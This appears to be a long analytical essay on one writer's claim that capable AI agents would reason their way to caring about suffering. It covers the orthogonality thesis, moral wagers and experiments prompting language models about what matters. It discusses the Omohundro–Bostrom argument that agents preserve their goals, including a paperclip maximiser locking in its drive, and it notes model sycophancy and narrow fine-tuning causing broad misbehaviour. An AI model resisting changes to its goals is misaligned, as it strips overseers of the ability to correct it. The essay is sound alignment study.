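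Campolo's better example is an antisocial person who learns which brain mechanisms contribute to their behaviour and spends a week experiencing the world as someone who isn't antisocial. They can then go back to their old life or take a pill that changes them. If they took the pill after becoming fully their old self again, with only the memories added, this would be good evidence that knowledge can move someone who started without the usual concern for others, but nobody knows what such a person would choose.

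There is little real-world evidence on either side. Campolo cites Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, who argues that the science doesn't support the view that psychopaths are untreatable. Therapy might work partly by making people more aware of the harm they do, but it can also change habits and incentives, and Campolo's case doesn't depend on it. A critic commenting on Campolo's December 2023 post *Free agents* recalled stories of attempts to teach sociopaths to care about other people. In those stories, the sociopaths came to understand other people's values better and used this to manipulate them. The critic wasn't sure where the stories came from.

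### Do the starting values wash out?

*Free agents* contains Campolo's most mechanical account of how reasoning could change an agent's goals. The agent has a map of the states of the world that it can reach, and an evaluation that gives each state a number. It tends to move towards states with higher numbers. Its designer chooses the initial evaluation, but the agent also learns to use "mental actions", such as loading information into a workspace, changing it and comparing it with something in memory. It learns these because they help with ordinary tasks. Sometimes a sequence of them ends in a new evaluation:

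new evaluation = update(old evaluation, knowledge, way of reasoning)

To show that this needs nothing mysterious, Campolo describes a robot that follows programmed rules and also stores a belief that yellow is the most important colour. At first the belief has no effect on the robot's actions. Then a monitoring mechanism detects that the actions conflict with the belief, makes the robot take an action that fits the belief better the next time, and overwrites the old rule. Eventually the robot picks yellow shoes over red ones for New Year's Eve. If you replace the belief about yellow with beliefs that the robot has reached by reasoning, you get a free agent.

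So reasoning can change what a machine aims for if someone builds it this way. One commenter asked how such an agent was any freer than an expected-utility maximiser, apart from being harder to predict. Campolo agreed that you could in theory describe the whole process as optimising one fixed function, but thought it more useful to think of the function as changing.

It is harder to say how much the old evaluation matters in the formula above. If its influence disappears as knowledge grows, very different agents will end up with similar values, but otherwise they may stay far apart however much they learn. The critic who brought up sociopaths saw the initial evaluation as "extremely central" and asked whether Campolo expected agents to converge regardless of where they started. Campolo expected some convergence, but didn't know how much, or for which environments and starting conditions,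 and wanted experiments to find out. That was reasonable in 2023, but his 2025 claim requires every conscious agent to converge on at least a minimal morality.

Another commenter on the same post, on the Effective Altruism Forum, was pessimistic. Campolo took the commenter's reason to be that our morality depends strongly on the "starting instinctual values" that evolution gave us. He replied with his example of the people who worry about wild snakes and insects. He also drew on work by Peter Tse, who traces morality to the human ability to use symbols and form abstract categories.

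This is a good reply to someone who thinks that instincts fix our moral views in detail. But an agent that began with no concern for anyone could have the same talent for abstraction and still have no concern to extend. To test Campolo's view, you would need to start agents with different values, including some with no concern for others, and see whether the differences shrank as they learned.

### Does unrestricted reasoning build in the motivation?

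In 2026 Campolo put less emphasis on consciousness and more on unrestricted reasoning, the condition that an agent's conclusions about what is worth doing, on any topic, can affect its actions. This excludes the stamp collector, whose conclusions about anything except stamps never affect what it does. But critics said that reasoning can't supply motivation by itself, and an agent that meets this condition is designed so that its conclusions can affect its actions. Campolo also requires that the agent isn't completely unmoved by what it finds important. Together, the two conditions come close to requiring that the agent want to do whatever it concludes is worth doing.

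In *Free agents*, Campolo considers the objection that an agent could learn moral facts and have no incentive to change its evaluation. One of his answers is to assume that the agent forms beliefs about value, which by definition make it update its evaluation to match. He admits that this answer works by "taking for granted what the objection claims is missing". He still thinks the assumption is plausible, because some facts, such as the existence of extreme suffering, seem to motivate some complex agents.

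Followers of Hume, who hold that beliefs need a desire to produce action, can still accept all this. On their view, Campolo's agent has a very general desire to do what it judges important, and it uses reasoning to work out what that is.

However, the general desire doesn't favour any particular conclusion. It would lead an agent that decided sand was important to pile up sand. So Campolo builds in the motivation to act on moral conclusions without building in the conclusions. This would still matter if such agents came to care about suffering, because designers would need to give them only an open-ended drive, which might be easier to specify than a full set of human values. The disagreement would then be about whether unrestricted reasoning leads to concern for others, and the general desire gives no evidence about that.

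Campolo makes roughly the same point about the debate over moral internalism. He writes that a properly engineered bomb will explode whether or not internalism is true. If someone can engineer an intelligent agent in the same way to kill enemy soldiers, it will kill them. For him, the important thing is whether the agent questions its own goals. But if an agent's design matters this much, the claim about every conscious agent is hard to maintain, unless no conscious agent could be designed like the one that kills soldiers.

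### Would an agent protect its current goals?

Campolo predicts that an agent able to modify itself will become more and more likely to act on its moral conclusions. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro and Bostrom make what looks like the opposite prediction, that capable agents will usually try to keep the goals they have. Their argument is simple. Suppose an agent wants to maximise U and is thinking about switching to another goal, V. Let π(U) be the best policy for achieving U, and π(V) the best policy for achieving V. Then, by definition,

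E[U | π(U)] ≥ E[U | π(V)]

The agent still has goal U when it decides, so it uses U to compare the two futures, and switching goals never looks better. For the same reason, Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to murder people.

The inequality applies to agents that judge a change by a fixed goal, while Campolo's agent judges it by what it currently finds worth doing when it reasons. One of Bostrom's exceptions to goal preservation is an agent with a final goal about its own values, such as wanting to be an agent that acts out of compassion. An agent that wants to act on whatever it finds most important is a similar case. The two predictions are compatible because they are about different kinds of agent.

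Goal preservation even supports Campolo's case once an agent has reached a moral conclusion. He writes that an agent that sees what matters can't go back, because acting morally includes making itself more likely to keep acting morally. This is the same as the Omohundro–Bostrom argument, with a moral goal in place of U.

The problem arises earlier, when moral conclusions control only some of the agent's decisions. Suppose they control 5% of its chances to modify itself, and the agent would use the first of these to make its moral motivation permanent. If its other motives are things like hunger and habit, which don't lead it to protect them from change, it doesn't matter how late that first chance comes. The probability of getting at least one in 60 opportunities is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. But suppose that a drive to make paperclips controls the other 95%, and that the agent would use the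 first of those chances to make that drive permanent. Then the moral motivation prevails only if it controls the very first opportunity, which has a probability of 5%. Campolo's picture fits humans and animals quite well, but it fits an AI with a strong, far-sighted goal of its own much less well.

Campolo makes a similar qualification in *Free agents*, saying that an agent would have no incentive to remove a mechanism that makes it act on its beliefs about value unless keeping the mechanism strongly conflicted with its initial evaluation. For a paperclip maximiser, keeping it would conflict very strongly.

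Campolo points to *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018), by the mathematician Olle Häggström, for the wider debate. Häggström tests the framework against self-referential goals, a challenge from physics, moral realism and the messiness of human motivation. He finds that these criticisms justify some caution about the framework's predictions but are far from conclusive. Moral realism threatens the framework only if an AI could discover the moral facts and discovering them would motivate it, so Häggström also discusses internalism. Campolo thinks this question matters less for an agent that can modify itself, since an occasional "spark" of moral motivation might be enough. The calculation above suggests that whether it is enough depends on what else motivates the agent.

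### Which versions of orthogonality he contradicts

In *Free agents* Campolo accepts that the orthogonality thesis is hard to refute if it says only that, for any goal, someone could create an intelligent agent with that goal. He also thinks that almost nobody in AI alignment has noticed Bostrom's caveat about motivating moral facts. His later claims conflict with some versions of the thesis and not with others:

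| Version | Does Campolo contradict it? |
| --- | --- |
| For any goal, an intelligent agent with that goal is possible | No |
| More or less any level of means-ends intelligence can go with more or less any final goal | No, if non-conscious optimisers can be that intelligent |
| A goal adds no difficulty beyond the difficulty of achieving it | Only if high intelligence requires consciousness or unrestricted reasoning |
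| A conscious agent could know everything relevant and keep any goal | Yes, since 2025 |
| An agent's values have nothing to do with its internal design | Yes, since 2023 |

Clipponscious, as Campolo describes it, has something like the blind spot that Yudkowsky said would count against his strong form of the orthogonality thesis. But the stamp collector doesn't need a blind spot, and Campolo accepts that such a machine seems possible. To undermine the strong form, he would have to show that machines like the stamp collector can't be as capable as conscious ones.

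Few people hold the last version in the table, and Campolo calls the idea that values are completely arbitrary a strawman. He gives the example of a robot with a humanlike brain and an ordinary education. Nobody would expect it to care only about cuddling elephants, and making it do so would require overriding most of its brain. The critic who brought up sociopaths didn't dispute this, and believed both that the orthogonality thesis is true and that human values aren't arbitrary.

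The question of which goals are likely leaves more room for disagreement. In the 2021 LessWrong discussion, a commenter wondered whether the strong form was meant to imply that no goals are more natural than others, or more likely to come out of a noisy process for creating agents. The commenter had seen no good argument for this and found it intuitively wrong. Campolo's hopes for AI depend on some goals being more likely than others, and on concern for others being one of the more likely ones.

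Bostrom doesn't seem to have replied to Campolo. Yudkowsky apparently commented on the 2021 post, since another commenter referred to "Eliezer's comment", but he doesn't seem to have answered the 2025 claim. Totschnig gave feedback on a draft of the 2025 post. The posts haven't had a large audience. Campolo's Effective Altruism Forum profile showed 139 karma (the forum's vote total), and *Free agents* had 17 points there. The forum's copy of the 2025 post drew two comments, an automatic summary and a remark that the summary was "ok". With so few readers, the lack of a reply from prominent defenders of the thesis is very weak evidence about whether they have one.

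## The dispute over moral realism and the evidence from language models

Campolo expects an agent that acts on whatever it concludes is worth doing to conclude that suffering matters, regardless of who suffers. An anti-realist thinks there is no such fact to find, so the agent might as easily conclude that nothing matters, or that only its own projects do.

### Two objections from 2021

In a comment on his 2021 post, Campolo imagined an AI that doesn't believe in divine commands but notices that some beings have conscious experiences. This seems "valuable in itself" to the AI, and it sees no other source of value, so it decides to act on this one. A commenter replied that humans can deny that anything is valuable in itself, so an AI can too. Campolo was assuming that the AI would be a moral realist and that it would agree with human realists about what is valuable.

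The same commenter pointed out that naturalism doesn't imply realism. By studying the world, scientists might discover that value is subjective, or that ethical systems are products of evolution and human invention, and that would support anti-realism. Campolo's own definition of naturalism, that we can know right and wrong by observation, doesn't imply realism either. If "wrong" just meant "disapproved of by my society", you could find out what is wrong by doing a survey. So finding "cruelty is wrong" in the knowledge base of Scientist AI wouldn't settle much until we knew what "wrong" meant there.

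Campolo had claimed only a "non-trivial chance" that the AI would reason as he imagined. He also told readers who disliked realism to think of the AI as an ideal observer, a well-informed and unbiased judge whose approval could serve as a moral standard. This doesn't require moral facts that hold regardless of what anyone thinks, but the ideal observer might not approve of anything.

The other objection came from the commenter who found fault with every moral theory so far and expected early AI philosophers to get ethics wrong too. They asked Campolo how moral reasoning tracks the truth, and how we could make sure an AI's does. They added that if there is no moral truth and we have to talk about "human values" or "my values" instead, we are back to a version of the ordinary alignment problem.

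Campolo replied with a task-based account of truth. If you change a belief in an AI's model of the world and the AI then fails at a task, the original belief was true for that task. Beliefs that pass this test across many tasks are simply true. He expected a general AI to learn about electromagnetism in this way, and eventually to learn that certain brain states correspond to pleasant experiences.

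This account works well for brain states. But if you changed an AI's belief that suffering is bad, it could still predict what people will do, cure diseases and build bridges. It would perhaps fail at reducing suffering, but only if someone had already given it that task. So the account explains how an AI could learn nearly everything about suffering except whether it is bad.

### The wager

In 2025 Campolo added the wager argument, which doesn't require the AI to know whether suffering is bad. Suppose an agent is 95% confident that nothing matters, and gives the other 5% to the view that suffering is bad. It can push a button that would save a stranger from 100 units of suffering, at no cost to itself. If nothing matters, pushing the button makes no difference to how good things are. If suffering is bad, pushing is better by 100 units. The expected value of pushing is therefore

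0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 100 = 5

and the expected value of doing nothing is 0. The answer would still be positive if the 5% were 0.05%.

The first zero is slightly misleading, because a nihilist thinks the outcome has no value at all, rather than a value of zero, so there is no number to multiply by 0.95. But the argument doesn't need the multiplication, as O'Neill argues about a similar wager in *A Normativity Wager for Skeptics* (2023). Pushing is no worse than not pushing if nothing matters, and better if suffering matters.

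Campolo compares his reasoning to an argument by the philosopher Michael Huemer. In *An Ontological Proof of Moral Realism* (2013), Huemer starts from a principle about reasons. You have a reason to do X if all of these hold:

- Knowing that P is true would give you a reason to do X.
- Knowing that P is false would give you no reason not to do X.
- You have some reason to believe P.

For example, Jack likes firing his gun in random directions in the woods. If he knew that a bullet would hit someone, he would have a reason not to fire, so even a small chance of this gives him some reason not to. The second condition excludes cases like moving because a meteor might hit the spot where you are standing, when it is just as likely to hit any other spot. Huemer then lets P be the claim that torturing babies for fun is objectively wrong. P might be true, and if it were false, that wouldn't give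 anyone a reason to torture babies, so we have a reason not to torture them.

Huemer goes further than Campolo. He argues that none of his premises depends on anyone's desires, interests or attitudes, so the reason they establish doesn't either. He concludes that at least one objective moral reason exists, and so moral realism is true because it *might* be true. Francén (2024) objects that this last part of the argument fails, because some of Huemer's considerations are about the wrong kind of independence from attitudes and others are unconvincing. Campolo can stay out of this dispute because he accepts that perhaps nothing matters, and argues only against acting as if nothing did.

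But the objection that Huemer takes most seriously is also a problem for Campolo. Suppose you give 10% credence to a theory on which you have a reason to do something. If the theory is false, you don't have that reason, and you would act on the theory only if you had a general wish to do whatever you have most reason to do. Huemer responds that this wish is part of being rational. If God told you that you had most reason to push a blue button, without telling you why, it would be rational to push it. Even if he is right, a stamp-collecting machine has no such wish, and would push the button only if that led to stamps.

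### Rival views

The wager gets harder if the agent also gives some credence to other views, such as the view that suffering is good, or egoism, on which only the agent's own experiences matter. The table shows the expected value of pushing each of two buttons. Both save a stranger from 100 units of suffering, but one also causes the agent 10 units of suffering. In each row, the remaining credence goes to the view that nothing matters.

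| Credences | Free button | Button that costs 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% suffering is bad | 5 | 4.5 |
| 5% suffering is bad, 1% suffering is good | 4 | 3.6 |
| 5% suffering is bad, 8% suffering is good | −3 | −2.7 |
| 5% suffering is bad, 20% egoism | 5 | 2.5 |
| 5% suffering is bad, 50% egoism | 5 | −0.5 |

When the stakes are equal, the view that suffering is good changes the result only if the agent finds it more plausible than the view that suffering is bad. Campolo thinks this won't happen. The view that suffering is bad rests on the fact that feeling good feels better than feeling bad, and he can't see how anyone could use that fact to support more suffering. This seems right. Egoism is a more serious rival because it starts from the same fact. It never changes what the agent does with the button that takes nothing from the agent, but it reverses the decision about the other button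 once the agent's credence in egoism passes 45%. If pressing that button made the agent lose 60 units, a credence of a little over 3% would be enough.

The stakes can also differ between views. Suppose the agent has 0.1% credence in a religion on which pushing the button is 10,000 units worse than not pushing it. This contributes −10, which outweighs the 5. Campolo thinks the evidence for such religions is poor, but that is a reason to give them a low credence, and the wager was supposed to work even for views with a low credence. He would need a principled reason to ignore the 0.1% credence in the religion but not a nihilist's 0.1% credence that suffering matters. All these sums also assume that we can measure the stakes of different moral theories in the same units, which isn't obvious.

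The "many-gods" objection to Pascal's wager is that betting on one god could anger another. O'Neill finds the same problem in a wager by the philosopher Guy Kahane, who argued that it's better to believe that some things matter than that nothing does. If what matters is very different from what you think, believing that things matter could lead you to do worse.

O'Neill avoids the problem by changing the choice. Her sceptic doesn't know whether there are any reasons to do anything, or what they would be. She can try to comply with whatever reasons apply to her, or not try, and only trying could lead to anything of value. Even if a demon would make the world go better if she didn't try, deciding not to try for that reason would already be trying to act on a reason. O'Neill thinks that considering this choice would motivate the sceptic to try, although she might remain a sceptic.

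O'Neill's version is less open to objection than Campolo's, but it doesn't tell the sceptic to reduce suffering. She might instead have reason to make the surface of the earth as purple as possible, or never to look at hedgehogs in the moonlight. To get from "do what matters, if anything does" to "reduce suffering", Campolo has to compare particular views about what matters, which means facing the rival views again. Campolo also quotes O'Neill's proposal that every biological agent able to represent value would be moved by the only option that offers possible value. She limits this to biological agents, noting that a computer could follow such a rule but someone would have to build it to.

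The wager is also aimed at nihilists, and few of the anti-realists on LessWrong are nihilists. A subjectivist thinks that her own goals give her reasons to act even if there are no objective values, so what happens in that 95% case still matters to her. If pushing the second button leaves her 10 units worse off by her own standards, its expected value is 0.05 × 90 − 0.95 × 10, or −5. If she already cares about strangers, she will push it without needing the wager.

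### Asking language models what matters

Shortly before the AFFINE seminar in spring 2026, Campolo published a collection of conversations with language models, most of them from August to December 2025. He used Perplexity Deep Research, Grok 4 Expert, Gemini 3 Pro Thinking, Olmo 3 32B Think and Dolphin Mistral 24B Venice Edition, an "uncensored" model that gives instructions for building a bomb if asked. He had about 20 to 30 pairs of prompts and answers.

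In a typical prompt, the model's assigned persona was a very intelligent, rational and unbiased philosopher who reasons from first principles and ignores majority opinion unless it is correct. In another, it was an observer of the universe who is "basically omniscient". The model then had to work out what matters and how to act. In some conversations, it first had to argue both for the view that some things matter and for the view that nothing does or that morality is relative, and then choose between them.

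With these prompts, the models tended to produce answers concluding that some things matter because of suffering, wellbeing and consciousness. The order of the two arguments didn't seem to be the main cause of this result. When Campolo offered a choice between consequentialism (judging actions by their results), deontology (judging them by duties and rules), virtue ethics and nihilism, the answers favoured consequentialism. But when he asked only "Does anything matter?", he got nihilistic or existentialist answers. The models also produced long arguments for nihilism when he requested them. A few prompts asking for the average philosopher's view produced answers that gave somewhat more space to justice and virtue.

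In his main example, Campolo asked Gemini to write a prompt that would elicit unbiased moral reasoning, then gave it that prompt. Gemini concluded that it should optimise "the Total Integral of Conscious Valence". When Campolo asked for advice on that basis, its suggestions included a plant-based diet, a career in mental health and replacing GDP with a measure of wellbeing.

Campolo thinks the most plausible explanation for the models' answers is that the models reason about how the world works, using skills they learned on other kinds of problems. On this account, the short question got a different answer because it didn't trigger much reasoning. Of the eight other explanations he considers, his second choice is that the models give the view of the average ethicist, with some bias from the prompts.

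### The conversation with Claude

In a follow-up post, Campolo gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a similar task. The model had to make the best case that some things matter and the best case that value is a human invention or an error, compare the two, and then write instructions that would make a language model act on the result.

Claude's case for value began with pain. If a being suffered intensely, but someone had rewired its brain so that it sincerely said it didn't mind, it would still seem badly off. This suggests that pain is bad because of how it feels and not just because we want to avoid it. The opposing case was that natural selection would have made us believe that pain is bad whether or not this was true. Claude treated this as a good reason to distrust our moral intuitions, but not as proof that there are no facts about value, since our other faculties also evolved and we use science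 to correct them. It also gave a version of the wager, and noted that this was a reason to act as if things matter, not to believe that they do.

Claude ended up with a view it called "perspectival moral realism", which holds that once conscious beings exist, there are facts about what is good or bad for them that don't depend on convention or preference. But it thought there are probably no moral facts independent of all minds, and that much of the dispute was about terminology. It conceded that the step from "this is bad for the one who suffers" to "others have reason to prevent it" was "a genuine gap in the argument".

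This is the gap between Campolo's two buttons, one that saves you from suffering and one that saves a stranger. An egoist could accept everything Claude said about pain and still push only the first. So even if we treat the conversation as good philosophy, it doesn't supply a reason to push the second, which is the part of the argument Campolo most needs.

Campolo was more interested in Claude's instructions. Claude instructed a model to keep reasoning carefully about what matters and to remain open to being wrong, whereas Gemini wrote a fixed principle to obey. He thinks Claude's approach is safer, because a fixed principle might lead to something terrible in an unusual case.

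### Did the models reason their way there?

The prompts may have suggested the answers. Gemini's prompt listed "the minimization of suffering" among the possible conclusions and allowed reasoning like Pascal's wager. Gemini also included a sample result in which the model decides to minimise suffering. Campolo then reused some of the prompt's phrases, such as "View from Nowhere", with Claude. He replies that asking a model to be rational could also push it towards Kant, and that some shorter prompts got the same answers. But those shorter prompts still included an instruction to answer as an observer of the universe, and the question without that framing got a different answer.

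The training data is a bigger problem. It contains a huge amount of human writing about suffering, including the arguments that Claude gave on both sides. Campolo argues that a simple average of this writing would favour Aristotle or Kant, whose ethical views philosophers have discussed most, rather than consequentialism. This is some evidence against simple averaging, but a prompt about being rational, impartial and guided by evidence could lead a model to imitate people who write that way, many of whom are consequentialists. Campolo accepts that this probably explains part of Perplexity's answer, which cited sources from effective altruism.

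His best evidence is about safety training, the stage at which developers train a model to be harmless. Dolphin Mistral and uncensored versions of Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave much the same answers as the other models. So safety training is probably not the only reason the models answer that suffering matters. But the uncensored models were still trained on human writing about ethics, so their answers don't help us tell reasoning from imitation.

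There are also too few conversations to show how often a model would give each answer, and Campolo chose the prompts and judged the results himself. He says he wouldn't be shocked if a model switched between realism and anti-realism depending on the wording, because of sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear). The conversations show only what the models write, and a model could write a moving essay about suffering and then ignore suffering while carrying out a task.

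Campolo proposes a procedure that would deal with some of these problems:

1. Start with a model that has had no training as an assistant. It could be an ordinary one, or a new one whose training data leaves out ethical philosophy and politics.
2. Train it to solve problems, from everyday reasoning to hard science, without including any moral dilemmas.
3. Ask it to compare the case that some things matter with the case that good and bad are human inventions, and then to suggest a change to itself that fits its reasoning and its conclusion.
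4. Make the change if it seems sensible, and repeat until further changes make little difference.

So far Campolo has tried the third step on Claude and something similar to the third and fourth on Gemini, and both models had already had the usual training. The version with filtered data would be a much better test. If a model that had never read moral philosophy concluded that strangers' suffering matters, this would be hard to explain as imitation of philosophers. The model could still pick up moral opinions from novels, news and even words like "cruel". In the fourth step, the people who decide which changes are "sensible" could also bring in their own values.

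Campolo ends the follow-up post by challenging anti-realists to say what mistake Claude made. He asks whether they think models can make progress on hard problems in mathematics and science but make foolish errors about ethics, even after carefully reviewing their own reasoning. He invites anti-realists to put their best argument into a similar prompt and try to get a model to reach a different conclusion about how to act. If they think safety training is getting in the way, he suggests using an uncensored model.

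The challenge is good, but an anti-realist has some good answers. One is that Claude itself pointed out the crucial gap. Another is that we can check a proof or run an experiment, but we have no agreed way to check whether a model's ethics is correct, so success in mathematics is weaker evidence about ethics than Campolo suggests. The test also measures the wrong thing, because many anti-realists want less suffering, so a model could accept their argument completely and still recommend the same actions.

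### What fine-tuning does to a model's stated values

Recent research helps show how much a model's stated ethics can depend on a small amount of training. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a small model, Mistral 7B, that they had trained to be helpful but not to be safe. They wrote four "constitutions", or sets of principles. Three were based on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and the fourth described an AI subordinate to humans. A larger model used each constitution to criticise and rewrite answers to harmful requests, and the researchers trained copies of the small model on the results. Each copy got 1,000 examples, only 500 of them about safety.

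The researchers then asked each copy whether it would say things like "I have a duty to follow certain moral rules". The copies generally expressed the values of their own constitutions, even when the safety examples covered only one kind of request, such as asking for help with harassment. For example, a copy trained this narrowly in consequentialism agreed significantly more with consequentialist statements than with deontological ones.

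These copies had learned the same things about the world from their original training before the researchers gave them different values. This counts against treating a model's choice of consequentialism as a discovery. Del Pinal and colleagues take their results to support the hypothesis that models learn to simulate many characters from their original training data, and that later training brings out one of them. If so, Campolo's prompts for a rational and unbiased philosopher may also bring out one of these characters.

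Campolo could reply that agreeing with a statement isn't the same as reasoning about what matters, and that a 7-billion-parameter model is far weaker than the ones he used. All four constitutions also taught the model to refuse harmful requests, so the experiment doesn't show that the minimal morality he cares about is equally easy to replace. But in earlier work that the paper builds on, narrow training made models behave badly across many other tasks, which suggests that this morality isn't very secure either.

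In 2025 Campolo called current language models "a perfect example" of AIs that don't become moral however much they know, unless someone gives them moral directives or other moral biases. He wrote that the usual training methods could make a model produce almost any statement, including harmful ones. His 2026 tests don't strictly contradict this, because a model may be able to work out that suffering matters when someone asks, without this affecting anything else it does. In Campolo's procedure, a person reads the model's conclusion and then changes the model to fit it. This could be a useful way to build a moral adviser, but the person, not the model's knowledge, connects the conclusion to the model's later behaviour.
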